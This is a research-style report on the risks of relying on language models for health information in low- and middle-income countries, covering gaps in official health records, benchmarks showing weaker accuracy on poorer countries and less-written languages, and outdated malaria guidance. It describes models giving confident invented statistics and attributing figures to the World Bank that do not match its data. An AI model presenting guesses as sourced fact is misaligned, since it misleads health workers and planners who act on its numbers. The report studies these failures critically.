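# Risks of relying on language models for health information in low- and middle-income countries

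## Who asks, what they ask, and which records could check the answer

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a computer program that writes answers to questions. It builds each answer piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are the roughly 130 countries, from Mozambique to Brazil, where national income per person falls below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. People there ask models health questions for much the same reasons as people elsewhere, and often also because the alternative is a hurried clinician or no one.

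A language model produces text that is likely given its training text, and this is often but not always true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support, such as a reference to a guideline that no ministry ever issued. Other errors come from the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text ends. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* describes a study in Lagos, Nigeria, in March 2024, in which doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with the help of a free version of ChatGPT whose training had ended in 2022. That training could not have included a treatment guideline from 2023. Many newer products search the web when they receive a question, so the accuracy of their answers depends partly on the pages they find.

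How much harm a wrong answer does depends partly on whether anyone can check it against a source that does not depend on the model. In health, that source is very often an official record, meaning something a state publishes or keeps: registered births and deaths, reports from clinics, surveys, outbreak reports, laws, and treatment guidelines.

### Three people with a question

A mother whose two-year-old has had a fever since yesterday asks whether the child needs a malaria test now or can wait until market day, when there is transport to the clinic. The national malaria guideline would settle her question, but as a member of the public she has probably never seen it.

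A clinical officer in Nairobi asks which antibiotic to give a child with pneumonia who once reacted badly to penicillin. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, but they deliver much of Kenya's primary care because physicians are scarce. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, note that such practitioners often face hard decisions with no senior colleague to consult. Help at this point could matter a good deal because, according to a figure they cite, 60% of deaths in LMICs from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system.

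The third person plans services for a district and has to order measles vaccine, so they ask how many children under the age of one live there. The answer could come from birth registrations, a census, a household survey or the clinics' own vaccination tallies, but any two of these would probably disagree.

There is little good data on how many people in LMICs ask models such questions. The communications firm Edelman (2026) polled people in 16 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, about health and trust. Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities* (2026) reports that 35% of people in the poll's global average used AI to manage their health, compared with 59% in the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country. However, Edelman left those first four countries out of the global average on at least one other question, so the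 35% is not a safe estimate for LMICs. WeeTracker's *AI Is Eating Nigeria Faster Than Expected Amid Comforts And Concerns* (2026) reports a survey by Google and the pollster Ipsos in which 88% of Nigerian adults had used a chatbot, though not necessarily for health, up 18 points from 2024. That number is so high that it probably describes Nigerians who are already well connected.

The figures for health workers are no more reliable. HELINA, an African association for health informatics, surveyed 22 people in Kenya's health sector in March and April 2026, including software developers and researchers as well as clinicians, and 14 of them (64%) used AI tools in health settings at least occasionally. *ChatGPT in healthcare* surveyed 747 professionals, most of them in Ecuador, between May and September 2023. It found that 32% had used ChatGPT at least once and 43% knew nothing about it, but those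 answers are now more than three years old. In the United States, a nationally representative poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, implies that about a third of the public used AI for health information in early 2026. A poll of that quality in even one LMIC would be more useful than all the other surveys combined. For now, it is reasonable to think that use in LMICs is substantial and rising, but the existing surveys are too weak to support a percentage.

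### Registers of births and deaths

Civil registration starts when a family or hospital reports a birth or death to a local registrar. For a death, a doctor should also certify the cause. A coder then assigns that cause a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list used to compare causes of death between countries.

Records are lost at each of these steps. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World health statistics 2026* estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported about 21 million of these deaths to WHO with a cause, and about 15 million with a detailed ICD code. After WHO excluded deaths whose recorded causes were too vague to use, about 12 million remained, a fifth of the total. The share in low- and middle-income countries must be lower, since rich countries register nearly all their deaths. WHO Africa reports that in most African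 countries, about 70% of deaths happen in communities with no system for certifying or reporting them. An older WHO assessment, covered in Down To Earth's *Only 10% deaths in Africa are registered*, put the share of African deaths that are registered at 10%.

The registers are also slow. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) reports that, as of the end of 2025, 18% of countries had reported mortality data within a year, and nearly a third had never reported causes of death. If a planner asks a model what people in the country died of last year, it will usually give an answer, even though in most places those data do not yet exist.

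Birth records are more complete. Close to eight in ten children under five worldwide have had their births registered, according to UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024), though in sub-Saharan Africa nearly half have not, as UNICEF's *Every Child Counted* (2025) reports. Registration can improve quickly. Get in the Picture's *Overview 2025 Progress Made on CRVS in Asia Pacific After Decade* (2025) found that, of 50 countries and territories surveyed in Asia and the Pacific, the number registering more than 90% of births within a year rose from 16 to 29 between 2015 and 2024. For deaths, the number rose from 17 to 30.

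Even with a good register, a country can have two official "birth registration rates" that differ substantially and are both correct. Our World in Data (2026) explains that registry figures typically give the percentage of all births that families registered, often within a set time, whereas household surveys give the percentage of living children under five whose births are on record. Checking a model's answer therefore requires knowing which rate it refers to.

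### Clinic returns and outbreak reports

For routine clinic reports, staff count the month's visits, diagnoses and vaccinations on a form or a tablet. The district office adds up the clinics' counts, and the ministry adds up the district totals. These totals cover only patients who visited clinics that reported, and private clinics and drug shops often do not report.

The Open Data Inventory, an index of what national statistical offices publish, gives a rough idea of how much of this reaches the public. In the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 17* (2026), the average health score rises from 42 out of 100 in 2016 to 51 in 2024. But the score for figures at roughly district level rose by only 3 points, from a very low base. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't help the vaccine planner, who needs district figures.

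Aid cuts have since weakened the returns. Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a UK parliamentary committee lists clinic-reporting, medicine-supply and civil registration systems among those that lost US funding in 2025. Donors can also delay the release of data. Around World AIDS Day in December 2026, Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* criticized the US government for again failing to release its HIV data, which outsiders need to tell whether the spending saves lives.

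Outbreak surveillance begins when a clinician suspects a disease such as cholera, sends a sample to a laboratory and notifies the district. The district notifies the ministry, which may have to notify WHO. The resulting count includes only cases that somebody suspected, tested and reported. COVID-19 gives the clearest measure of how far such a count can fall short. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, while WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than past trends predicted. The gap includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their care, so not all of it is under-reporting. But there was nearly one additional death for each reported one in 2020 and about nine in 2023, and WHO attributes the later figure largely to countries testing less. These figures are global. The outlook for LMICs has worsened since then. Yukiko Nakatani,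 a WHO official, said in 2026 that cuts to foreign health aid had disrupted surveillance systems, Scientific American reported.

### Household surveys after the 2025 cuts

Where registers and returns are incomplete, much of the information about a population's health comes from household interviews. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are the main example. Roughly every five years in each country, interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of households with a standard questionnaire on topics including births, child deaths, vaccination, contraception and HIV. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* points out that the results also served as an independent check on official records. Abdel Ghany counts more than 450 DHS surveys in over 90 countries from 1984 to 2025.

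The UN's population figures rely heavily on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), especially for the least developed countries. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting at which John Wilmoth of the UN Population Division said that DHS supplied 16% of the data on under-five mortality behind the UN's 2024 estimates. For the least developed countries, DHS supplied 57% of the data on under-five mortality and 48% of the data on adult mortality. If a model gives a child mortality rate that matches both the UN database and the ministry's strategy, all three figures may therefore come from a single survey. Their agreement is useful for confirming that the model reproduced the figure correctly, but it is little evidence that the survey was right.

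The United States paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys until early 2025. It then cancelled a $236.8 million contract that was to run from 2024 to 2029, halting more than two dozen surveys already under way, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Abdel Ghany puts the number affected at about 60, including those still being planned. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave an emergency grant of $39 million to ICF, the US company that runs the programme, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million.

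The rescue has preserved only part of the programme. PRB reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. The DHS Program says its data archive remains open and free, and its user forum and training pages remain available without active staff support. At the end of August 2026, Abdel Ghany found that the emergency money was paying to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, that training for national staff and research on survey methods had ended, and that the programme still had no clear governing structure. The Gates grant expires in June 2028, and a UN task force plans to propose a longer-lasting arrangement in March 2027. As of late 2026, planners can still look up the old surveys, but many countries have no firm date for the next one.

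National statistical offices cannot easily fill the gap either. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), the same UN body, the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, wrote to the offices of 130 LMICs, and 68 replied. Of the 65 that found the questions relevant, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed. Because barely half the offices replied, these figures are better evidence that cuts occurred than of their extent. Censuses supply the denominator for almost every health rate, but the UN Statistics Division counts 31 countries or areas that held none between 2015 and 2024, 14 of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

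Language models are also starting to help produce the records. ICF is developing a tool that drafts a survey's final report from its standard tables. PRB reports that the draft was 86% accurate in a test on Lesotho, whose real report the developers had held back from training. A human editor would presumably catch many of the remaining errors, but the tables are still a better check on a model's answer than a report drafted by another model.

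### Laws and treatment guidelines

A gazette is the periodical in which a government publishes its laws and regulations. In many countries a rule has no force until it appears there, and amendments are published in later issues. To find out whether a community health worker may legally dispense an antibiotic, a planner may have to find an act, two amendments and a ministerial regulation, printed years apart and perhaps scanned as images without searchable text.

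Committees convened by a ministry of health write national treatment guidelines, often adapting WHO's recommendations to the drugs and tests the country can afford. Separate programmes for malaria, HIV or tuberculosis may issue their own. When the recommended drug changes, the old edition stays in clinics and online, so two official documents contradict each other for some years.

Completeness is harder to measure for documents than for deaths, and the closest evidence concerns government information in general. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 16* (2026), 141 UN member states had laws guaranteeing public access to information by 2026. The Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian organisation, tested the guarantee by sending identical requests to authorities in 76 countries. It received full disclosure for 42% of the requests and no substantive response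 to 38%. The test was global and not specific to health, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results when a district officer writes to the capital for a missing regulation.

### From source to consequence

The vaccine order shows how source, answer, check, decision and consequence connect. The model draws on whatever text it has about the district, perhaps a projection from a twelve-year-old census, and gives a number in a confident sentence. The planner may compare that number with birth registrations, clinic tallies or the last survey before ordering doses. If the order is too large, vials expire in the fridge, and if it is too small, the nurse sends children home without a vaccine.

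An error can come from the source or from the answer, and checking is the last chance to catch it before somebody acts on it. Some errors are easy to catch even without a record. *Health information for all* (2024), from HIFA, a network on access to health information, quotes a *BMJ* article in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was asked in Vietnamese about the symptoms of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, and replied with information on Parkinson's disease. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, HIFA's coordinator, commented that a user would doubtless reject such an answer, and that plausible misinformation does more harm. A vaccine target that is 20% too low, for example, is plausible, and only a birth register, a clinic tally or a survey would expose it.

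Pakenham-Walsh also argued that models, despite their current faults, could greatly widen access to health information in less-spoken languages. This matters for the last link, because the consequence of using a model depends on what would have happened without it. A planner with no model might well have copied last year's order, which may have been based on the same outdated census.

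## What models know less well: poorer countries and less-written languages

Whether a language model can suggest a better vaccine order than repeating last year's depends first on how much text about the district it was trained on. Training data probably includes very little about a district in Niger, and much less than about one in France. A health worker in Niger may well ask in Hausa, which is a further difficulty because Hausa has far less text online than French.

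### How a missing fact becomes a confident number

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A single appearance of a fact changes them very little. The share of French one-year-olds vaccinated against measles appears regularly in newspapers, ministry pages and parliamentary debates, so training strengthens the link between the question and the right number many times. The figure for Niger may appear only in a survey report and a few documents that cite it. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) cites earlier studies in which models made more errors about less popular subjects.

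The shortage of training text begins with who writes online. *Implicit bias in digital health* describes how countries with high internet use produce a disproportionate share of digital text. People without internet access, who are often older, poorer or far from a city, appear in training text mainly when journalists and others write about them. An audit of text, speech and video datasets by Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), found that South American material made up less than 0.2% of them on average.

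How a figure is presented also matters. A newspaper sentence puts the country, vaccine, year and percentage together, which suits a program that learns by predicting the next word. In a survey report, the percentage sits in a table cell, with the vaccine at the top of the column and the country perhaps only on the cover. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *NaijaFacts*, a test of models on Nigerian statistics, that this is why models miss figures anyone can download. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by training a model on the same figures in prose.

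When asked for a country's health statistic, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For France, most of that probability should fall on numbers close to the true one. For Niger, it is spread over many percentages that would be believable for a poor country in the Sahel, and the software picks one. The model seldom answers "I don't know", because questions about percentages in its training text are usually answered with a percentage, so the reader sees an equally confident sentence for both countries.

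Developers train models to decline some questions. In *TiEBe*, a test on news events, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) found that most models refused much more often when an event fell after their knowledge cutoff. But a recent date is an obvious sign that a model may not know the answer, and a question about measles in Niger contains no comparable sign. Moayeri and colleagues extracted a number from 89% of the replies to their statistical questions. Some models cited the World Bank for figures that did not match the Bank's.

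The tests encourage guessing to some extent. Moayeri and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, as did Afolabi and colleagues, and the Nigerian test counts a refusal as an error. The scores are therefore good evidence of recall but only weakly indicate how often a chatbot would answer an ordinary user with "I don't know".

### The same question about different countries

For *WorldBench*, Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics in about 200 countries. Maternal mortality was the only direct measure of health. The others included population, access to electricity and women's share of seats in parliament. The ground truth, meaning the answer that testers treat as correct, was the Bank's average over the past three years. The size of an error was the gap between the two numbers, divided by the larger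 of them:

error = |model's answer − World Bank's figure| ÷ the larger of the two

If the Bank reports 400 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model answers 300, the error is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25.

The average error was 0.32 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income. All 20 models did worse on some regions than on others, and the order of regions from best to worst was much the same across models.

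Differences between data sources may explain some of the gap, but they cannot explain all of it. The Bank's figures for countries with weak registers are often estimates, so a model that repeats a national survey correctly could be marked wrong because the Bank uses a different number. Afolabi and colleagues note, for example, that the Bank and national survey reports disagree on fertility rates. But the pattern held on each of the 11 statistics, including women in parliament, who can be counted without a household survey.

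*TiEBe* tests models on events instead of statistics. Almeida and colleagues took Wikipedia's lists of each year's notable events in 22 countries, from 2015 to April 2025, and collected the news articles those lists cite. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to turn the articles into more than 17,000 questions in English. In April 2025, they tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, and its grades agreed with a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

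Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States. The gap was widest, at 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Restricting the test to events before 2023, which should have been in all nine models' training data, narrowed the widest gap by only one point, so training cutoffs explain almost none of it.

Accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). The correlation with population was only 0.15. Economy size here means total national income, not income per person, so India and Indonesia count as large economies. The Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and life expectancy, is closer to what people usually mean by a poor country, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.55. The test probably understates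 the problem, because most African countries have so few events on Wikipedia's lists that they are hard to include, and models presumably recall those countries worst.

The newest of these country comparisons, from October 2026, fits the pattern less closely. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that each required a list of three to ten items, such as the nominees for an award. GPT-5.4 did best among models answering without extended reasoning, scoring 36.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it answers, scored 60.7. Models were weakest on African and Asian topics, as expected, but South American topics were among the easiest, even though South America supplies so little training data. These results are weak evidence for health, because 78% of the questions are about North America,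 which leaves few for the other continents, and the topic categories include sport, films, food and travel but not health.

### Nigerian statistics in five languages

*NaijaFacts*, from November 2026, is the most useful of these tests for a health planner because it covers health statistics and varies the country and the language separately. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions on the country's population and health, then translated them into English. Each question also has versions about the United Kingdom and the United States. With five languages and three countries, the test collects 1,500 answers from each model.

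If a model gives the right figure in English but a wrong one in Yorùbá, the language caused the error. Afolabi and colleagues call this the language effect. They call it the knowledge effect when the model is wrong in all five languages, most likely because it never stored the fact.

The reference answers come from official sources. For Nigeria, these are the National Population Commission, the National Bureau of Statistics and the country's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, whose report supplies 81 of the 100 answers. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up each official figure, and the question writers then verified it.

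All eight models were tested in 2026. Six were large general models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from Europe, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 from China. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were much smaller models adapted to African languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all eight.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
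|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

One question asks for the age range of the Nigerian women interviewed in the 2024 survey. The correct answer is 15 to 49 years. A standing instruction tells the model to reply with only the answer. The prompt then asks for an answer in a language such as Yorùbá and gives the question in that language. Claude Opus 5, which is also one of the models being tested, compares the reply with the correct answer and labels it "correct" or "incorrect". It accepts different wording and small rounding differences, such as 89% for 88.9%. "Odun 15 si 49", the Yorùbá for "15 to 49 years", is marked correct. A refusal or a wrong range, such as 15 to 64 (an invented example), would be marked incorrect.

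All eight models answered this question correctly in English. Seven did so in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. The four errors in Yorùbá are due to language alone, since every model answered correctly in English. But the question is unusually easy because these surveys normally interview women aged 15 to 49 in any country, so a model could get it right without having stored anything about Nigeria. On average, the models scored 8.6% on questions from the same survey report.

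Models fail on most Nigerian facts even when asked in English. Changing an English question from the UK or US to Nigeria lowers scores by about 30 points, while asking the Nigerian question in Yorùbá instead of English lowers them by 9. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, and on Nigerian statistics it clearly does. Even Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, which scored between 66% and 79% on British and American statistics, scored only 28% or 29% on Nigerian ones in English.

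Comparing 30 points with 9 makes language look less important than it is, because a model that scores 20% in English can lose at most 20 points. Switching from English to Yorùbá removes 44% of the correct answers about Nigeria, 44% of those about the UK and 47% of those about the US. Switching the country to Nigeria while staying in English removes about 60%, so the country still matters more than the language, but not three times as much.

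The averages also combine very different results from individual models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 lost almost no accuracy on British and American facts when asked in Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost roughly two thirds of their correct answers. Stronger models thus seem to be closing the language gap, but they still get about seven in ten Nigerian statistics wrong.

To test whether the models were failing only to express the answers, the team asked the Nigerian questions again in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average scores moved by less than 2 points in every language, which rules out trouble with writing Yorùbá as the main cause. But asking in English raised the score by 9 points, so some of the loss must occur when the model interprets the Yorùbá question or recalls the answer from it. The test therefore does not support the team's claim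 that a model which fails in Yorùbá lacks the fact.

Two of the team's other arguments are weaker than they look. The team infers that online prominence cannot explain the Nigerian deficit, because models scored about the same on the US as on the UK, although the US has far more text online. But both countries may have passed the point where more text helps. The team also rejects the idea that the 2024 survey was too recent for the models to have learned it, because they scored no better on questions from the 2006 census (9.2%), but there were only three of those questions. Recency is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap, since the UK and US answers also date from 2020 or later, but it could explain part of it.

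A vaccination rate that is 5 percentage points too low and one that is 50 points too low both score zero, so planners cannot tell from the scores how far off the answers were. Claude Opus 5 did the grading, and no human graded a sample to check it.

Afolabi and colleagues then extended the test to all 54 African countries, using only English and Claude Opus 5. The model answered about 120 questions on each country. It correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics. Its overall score ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. Its score for Niger was 42%, slightly above the average, though that includes the easy questions on culture and politics.

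This contrast could easily mislead a user. A district officer who tests a model by asking about the president, the capital and a well-known festival will probably get correct answers, and may then trust its figure for anaemia in pregnancy. Models have trouble with numbers for every country. An earlier test on US counties, cited by the team, found accuracy of 57% on narrative questions and under 16% on numerical ones. But models still scored higher on UK and US statistics than on those of any African country.

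In contrast, *Afri-MCQA*, an earlier project by Tonja and colleagues, found that language was a larger obstacle than missing knowledge about Africa. Its questions concerned everyday culture, information that models mostly contain. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that the main obstacle to answering a health question depends on the kind of question. Nigeria's stunting rate is a local fact that models probably lack in every language. The danger signs of pneumonia are much the same everywhere, and English medical text covers them thoroughly, so the obstacle for a Yorùbá speaker is mostly language.

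### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text on which to train a model, even if many people speak it. Nigeria's main languages each have tens of millions of speakers, yet Wikipedia has between a tenth and a thousandth as many articles in them as in better-supported languages of similar size. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues found that 53 of the 341 languages with an active Wikipedia are African, though people speak more than 2,000 languages on the continent. Those 53 together have less than 5% of all articles. In FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages that developers use to train models, African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents, while French alone makes up 7%.

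The label "low-resource" has no fixed boundary. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, class Hindi and Indonesian as high-resource but Bengali and Urdu as low-resource, and other researchers class Vietnamese as low-resource. Wikipedia article counts can also mislead. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, the fewest of the languages in *NaijaFacts*, but models lost less than 3 points on Nigerian questions in Pidgin because so much of its vocabulary comes from English.

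Scarce text gives a model fewer examples of a language's grammar and vocabulary, and fewer still of its medical terms. It can also cause problems with how models split text into short fragments, called tokens, before processing it. Yang and colleagues point out that the splitting rules can break words in some languages into more pieces, each less meaningful. Azime and colleagues suspect this is why translation into Amharic, which has its own script, lags behind.

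The report mostly compiles earlier tests of models from 2024 and 2025, on general tasks such as sorting texts by topic, reading comprehension, arithmetic and translation. Across seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 in English and 67 in 14 African languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an older model that users can run on their own computers, averaged 81 in English and 44 in the African languages. A clinic that needs an offline model may therefore face a much larger language gap than one with a good connection.

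Models' performance also varies widely among African languages. It was usually best in Swahili, while Wolof, Luganda and Oromo were among the worst. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted Kinyarwanda texts by topic about as well as English ones, but that is far easier than answering the clinical questions collected from Rwandan community health workers in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). For languages such as Fon, Tigrinya and Bambara, GPT-4o often replied in English or declined to answer, which a user would at least notice.

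Azime and colleagues rate 15 African languages, including Yorùbá, as "fully ready", meaning that enough data and speakers exist to build safety tests in them. The rating does not mean that models are safe to use in these languages. Yorùbá had the lowest scores in *NaijaFacts*.

### Medical questions in less-written languages

The 2024 *BMJ* analysis that described GPT-3.5's muddled answer in Vietnamese said that models could narrow the digital divide in health information but that the evidence pointed towards widening it, according to the key messages that HIFA reproduces. Its reason was that most models performed badly in languages like Vietnamese. Neil Pakenham-Walsh's argument that models could still greatly increase access in such languages is compatible with this, since everyone's access might improve while the gap between languages grows. Settling the question requires knowing how good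 the answers are in each language.

The largest attempt to measure this is GlobMed-Bench, by Yang and colleagues. They used a model to translate six existing sets of medical questions, mostly multiple-choice exam questions, into 12 languages, four of which they class as low-resource: Swahili, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. They ran 56 models from 2024 and 2025 five times on each of 9,670 questions in every language, which produced more than 32 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score across all languages, at 77%, just ahead of o4-mini and GPT-5. The weakest model scored about 15%.

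Nearly every model did significantly worse in the four low-resource languages than in the questions' original language. Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu were the hardest. The main comparison shows whether each gap is statistically significant, but a significant gap can still be small.

The tested model may also fail a question in Wolof, for example, because the translating model garbled it. Medical experts rated samples of 300 translations in six languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá but not Wolof or Zulu.

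Exam questions also differ from what patients ask, so Yang and colleagues added a test of 30 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health conversations, in six languages including English, Swahili and Yorùbá. They report that differences between languages persisted. However, a model appears to have graded the English answers, while human experts graded the others. If so, the English and Swahili scores cannot be compared, because a gap could come from the graders rather than the answers.

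Yang and colleagues had more encouraging results with small models. They trained four of them further on their translated medical material, and one, Qwen3-4B, rose from 44% to 62% on average across the 12 languages. In low-resource languages, the largest gain was more than threefold. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the same kinds of question, since the training and test material came from the same sources. By contrast, the small adapted models in *NaijaFacts* scored no more than 15% on Nigerian statistics. Teaching a model to handle general medicine in Yorùbá looks much easier than teaching it facts that its training text barely contains. This is one reason to retrieve the official document when a user asks a question. In *ListQA*, supplying the source page raised scores by 34 to 65 points.

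Translated exams cannot show how people phrase their own questions. The best evidence here on that comes from a study in Nepal. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) recruited 9,035 people between October 2023 and February 2024. About a fifth were female community health volunteers, and the rest came from schools, colleges, mothers' groups and community meetings. Participants asked a chatbot about menstruation, sex, contraception and similar subjects. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, either alone or with 22 Nepali health leaflets, booklets and training manuals. Four reproductive health specialists judged the answers to about 14,000 questions.

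The specialists rated about 62% of the answers accurate (the paper's discussion gives 59%) and 14% inaccurate, with most of the rest partly accurate. Only 35% were "proper", which the team defined as accurate, complete, in the language of the question and free of other faults. The most common fault by far was incompleteness, found in 74% of answers. Much of this was because the team limited the length of answers, which cut off 65% of them in mid-sentence. The specialists judged 98 answers (less than 1%) unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if, for example, it advised somebody suffering violence to keep quiet.

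The team did not ask the same questions in English, so we can't tell how much of this was due to Nepali. Some faults clearly came from the language. About one question in ten was asked in Nepali but answered in English, and 7.5% of answers mixed languages, sometimes adding Hindi. It is also unclear whether the chatbot left users better off, because the study did not compare it with the alternatives. Stigma and poor access to information keep many Nepalis from asking anyone about these subjects, and an anonymous chatbot that is right about 60% of the time may be better than silence or a rumour. It may also be worse than a volunteer who knows the answer.

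GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Sharma and colleagues also put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, which answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5. These questions must have been harder than most, or marked more strictly, because GPT-3.5 had answered 62% accurately overall. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were in Nepali written in Latin letters. It did better when it answered the same kind of question in Devanagari, the script of Nepali books and newspapers. Most users in the study typed their questions in Latin letters.

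## Out-of-date guidance and false claims in a model's sources

Language models usually have enough English text to draw on when answering a question about malaria, but much of that text is old and some of it was never true. A model has no list of the guidelines currently in force. Its training data mixes old and new editions of guidelines with the articles, leaflets and exam questions that repeat them. When it searches the web, it adds whichever pages rank highest, including those of companies selling products.

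### A malaria rule that changed in 2022

Suppose a clinical officer in rural Tanzania sees a woman who is eight weeks pregnant and has malaria without signs of severe illness. Until November 2022, WHO recommended quinine every eight hours for seven days, with the antibiotic clindamycin if the clinic had it. Other patients received an artemisinin-based combination, but WHO advised against these drugs in the first three months of pregnancy because they had harmed embryos in animal studies. On 25 November 2022, WHO made one of these combinations, artemether-lumefantrine, the preferred treatment in early pregnancy as well, taken twice a day for three days.

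A model that repeats the old guidance would have a woman with malaria in early pregnancy take 21 doses of quinine instead of 6 of artemether-lumefantrine. An inter-agency brief, *Treatment of uncomplicated P. falciparum malaria in the first trimester of pregnancy* (2023), lists quinine's side effects as nausea, headache, ringing in the ears and sometimes low blood sugar, which is a particular risk in pregnancy. Many women do not finish the course. In later pregnancy, where trials exist, treatment failed six times as often with quinine as with artemether-lumefantrine. Malaria in early pregnancy can make the mother anaemic and kill the fetus.

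*Pregnancy outcomes after first-trimester treatment with artemisinin derivatives versus non-artemisinin antimalarials* (Saito, McGready and colleagues, 2023) pooled records from 12 groups of pregnant women, 11 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Miscarriage, stillbirth or a major birth defect occurred in 4.8% of pregnancies treated with artemether-lumefantrine in the first trimester and 9.2% of those treated with oral quinine. If the drug explains the whole gap, the old rule of giving quinine leads to about one additional loss or serious defect for every 23 women treated. That is very uncertain, because nobody has randomised women in early pregnancy to the two drugs. After adjustment for age, previous pregnancies and calendar year, the reduction in risk with artemether-lumefantrine could plausibly be anything from 8% to 64%. WHO rated the evidence as low-certainty but still made a strong recommendation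 for artemether-lumefantrine.

The old rule, which recommended quinine for malaria in early pregnancy, would do most harm to the patients of clinicians who ask about pregnancy. Even before the rule changed in 2022, women in early pregnancy in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to get an artemisinin combination than quinine, partly because health workers often did not ask whether they were pregnant. A clinical officer who does ask, and then types "eight weeks pregnant" into a model that has the old rule, would get a recommendation for quinine, the worse drug.

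### Why the old rule stays in circulation

*Evidence for treating malaria with artemisinin-based combination therapy in the first trimester* (Gutman and Chico, 2020) states in the present tense that WHO recommends quinine in the first trimester. That was true when the article was written, but WHO has since changed its recommendation, and the article is still online. The abstract of a study that helped change the recommendation, published by Saito and colleagues in January 2023, begins with the statement that quinine with clindamycin "is recommended" in early pregnancy and ends with the conclusion that clinicians should prefer artemether-lumefantrine.

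A careful reader would check the date at the top of a page of malaria guidance, but nothing in the sentence recommending the old treatment shows that it is out of date. WHO has since changed its recommendation, but the old sentences remain in the training text, and the new rule can influence the model only through newer text. The model may recommend the old drug or combine the two rules, for instance by recommending artemether-lumefantrine but only from the fourth month of pregnancy.

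*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which draws its examples from cancer guidelines, points out that outdated advice is harder to detect when the model supports it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. In the malaria case, a clinical officer who looked up the animal studies would find that they are real.

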